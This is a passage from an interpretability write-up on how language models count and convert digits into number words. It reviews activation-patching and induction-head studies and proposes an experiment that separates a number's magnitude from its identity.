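The median ratio between the limits was 1.00. Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the differences in the table don't favour either format. Either these models don't keep the count in one of the two formats, or converting such short numbers barely affects their performance.

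The wrong answers narrow this down a little. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 too low in both formats, for example writing "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. The model must have lost the hundred before it wrote its answer. But Gemini reasons in text first, so it may already have written the wrong number in digits there. Gemma answers immediately, and it was often exactly 10 too low, again in both formats.

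When asked to answer in words alone, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 40 of 160 replies. In the rest, it stated the count in digits and then put it into words, which made the conversion visible. The table leaves it out for this reason.

Dai and Fan also looked at where the answer forms inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters when they count, copy a number from the prompt or look up a number in a short list. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a prompt that had a different answer, and recorded the first layer at which this usually made the model give that other answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, that was layer 68 for counting and copying and layer 65 for lookup.

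Under the triple-code model, the three tasks wouldn't all follow the same path, because copying a number doesn't require its magnitude. In the transformers, their paths at least end in the same place. This finding is modest because all the answers were in digits, and any model must eventually raise the score of the token it outputs.

One model, gpt-oss-120b, showed signs of an earlier stage. From layer 20, the activation largely determined the count, but in directions that the output layer doesn't use to choose the answer. The count moved into the output directions only at layer 27 of 36. Dai and Fan describe this as a change from one code to another. Repeating the test with answers in words would show whether the earlier code is the same for 42 and "forty-two".

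### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The triple-code model's direct route resembles an older idea from the psychology of reading, that one route turns letters into sounds and another goes through the meaning of the whole word. One patient who had lost the letter-to-sound route read "canary" as "parrot".

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division among attention heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token induction heads copy text one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the end of a word and carry over the whole word, even when it consists of several tokens.

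With the token heads removed, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. When asked to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, much as the patient did. With the concept heads removed, it became worse at translation and synonyms but still copied well. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

The concept heads also seem to carry a word's meaning without its language. In one example, researchers took these heads' output while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of a different group, called function-vector heads, changed the language but not the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a related pattern. Many features in its middle layers respond to the same text in English,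 French and Chinese, while those near the input and output are more specific to one language.

A model can copy 342 token by token, but it can't write "three hundred forty-two" that way because the prompt contains none of those words. The results of Feucht and colleagues suggest that it might instead use concept heads to carry the number and function-vector heads to choose the format, though they didn't test numbers.

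Such a route would go through meaning, but not necessarily through magnitude. The heads could carry only the identity of 7, which is enough to produce "seven" or "siete" but doesn't represent 7 as closer to 8 than to 2. Dehaene's direct route carries the same kind of information. Evidence that a model converts numbers with its concept heads would therefore not settle the main question of whether the conversion uses magnitude.

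### An experiment to find the direct route

A search found no causal studies of the conversion from digits to words, but one result on addition is suggestive. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) asked Mistral 7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234, and replaced the activation of the final 8 in 5678 with that of the final 9 in 9999. A probe could read the whole value 9999 from the replacement activation. But the answer changed as if the first number had become 5679, so the model had used the digit rather than the whole value.

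The same swap would be an easy first test of conversion. If the model were writing 5678 in words and the swap only changed "eight" to "nine", the model would be converting digits one at a time. But this wouldn't rule out a role for magnitude, because the model might compute the size of the altered number at a later token.

A better test would change a number's size and its identity separately. Researchers would first have to find the directions that carry size. Probes aren't enough, because models often don't use the information that probes find. Juan and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a set of directions until swaps along them change the answer. Researchers could use this method to find the directions for size, with questions such as whether a number is greater than 5. These directions may not match the waves found in earlier models. In Gemma 4, the 11 directions most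 similar to such waves produced only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. A second set of directions, trained on copying numerals and perpendicular to the first, could stand for identity.

The researchers would then ask the model to write 7 as a word and make one change at a time:

| Change to the activation for 7 | Direct route | Route through magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Give it the size of 2 | "seven" | "two" or a nearby number |
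| Remove its size | "seven" | an unreliable answer |
| Give it the identity of 2 | "two" | "seven" or a nearby number |

Each change needs a control. If giving 7 the size of 2 doesn't change the word the model produces, the same swap must still make the model answer that the number is less than 5. Otherwise the swap may have failed.

In the counting experiments, models often recalculated the count after an edit in an early layer, so researchers would have to repeat the swap over several layers. They could find the right layers as Mamidanna's group did, by blocking the last token's access to the number one layer at a time.

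Errors on longer numbers would also help show which route a model uses. A model that relied on an approximate magnitude code would make near misses, such as "three hundred forty-one" for 342. If that code were logarithmic, the same small disturbance should cause larger errors for larger numbers, about 1 at 100 and 9 at 900. Errors on the direct route should affect single digits, as in "three hundred fifty-two" for 342. A model could also use both routes, in which case it might fail only when both are disrupted.

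The experiment could also fail at the first step, because size and identity may be so entangled that any directions controlling comparison also determine the exact word. Such a model would have no separate magnitude code to bypass, so the choice between Dehaene's two routes wouldn't apply to it.
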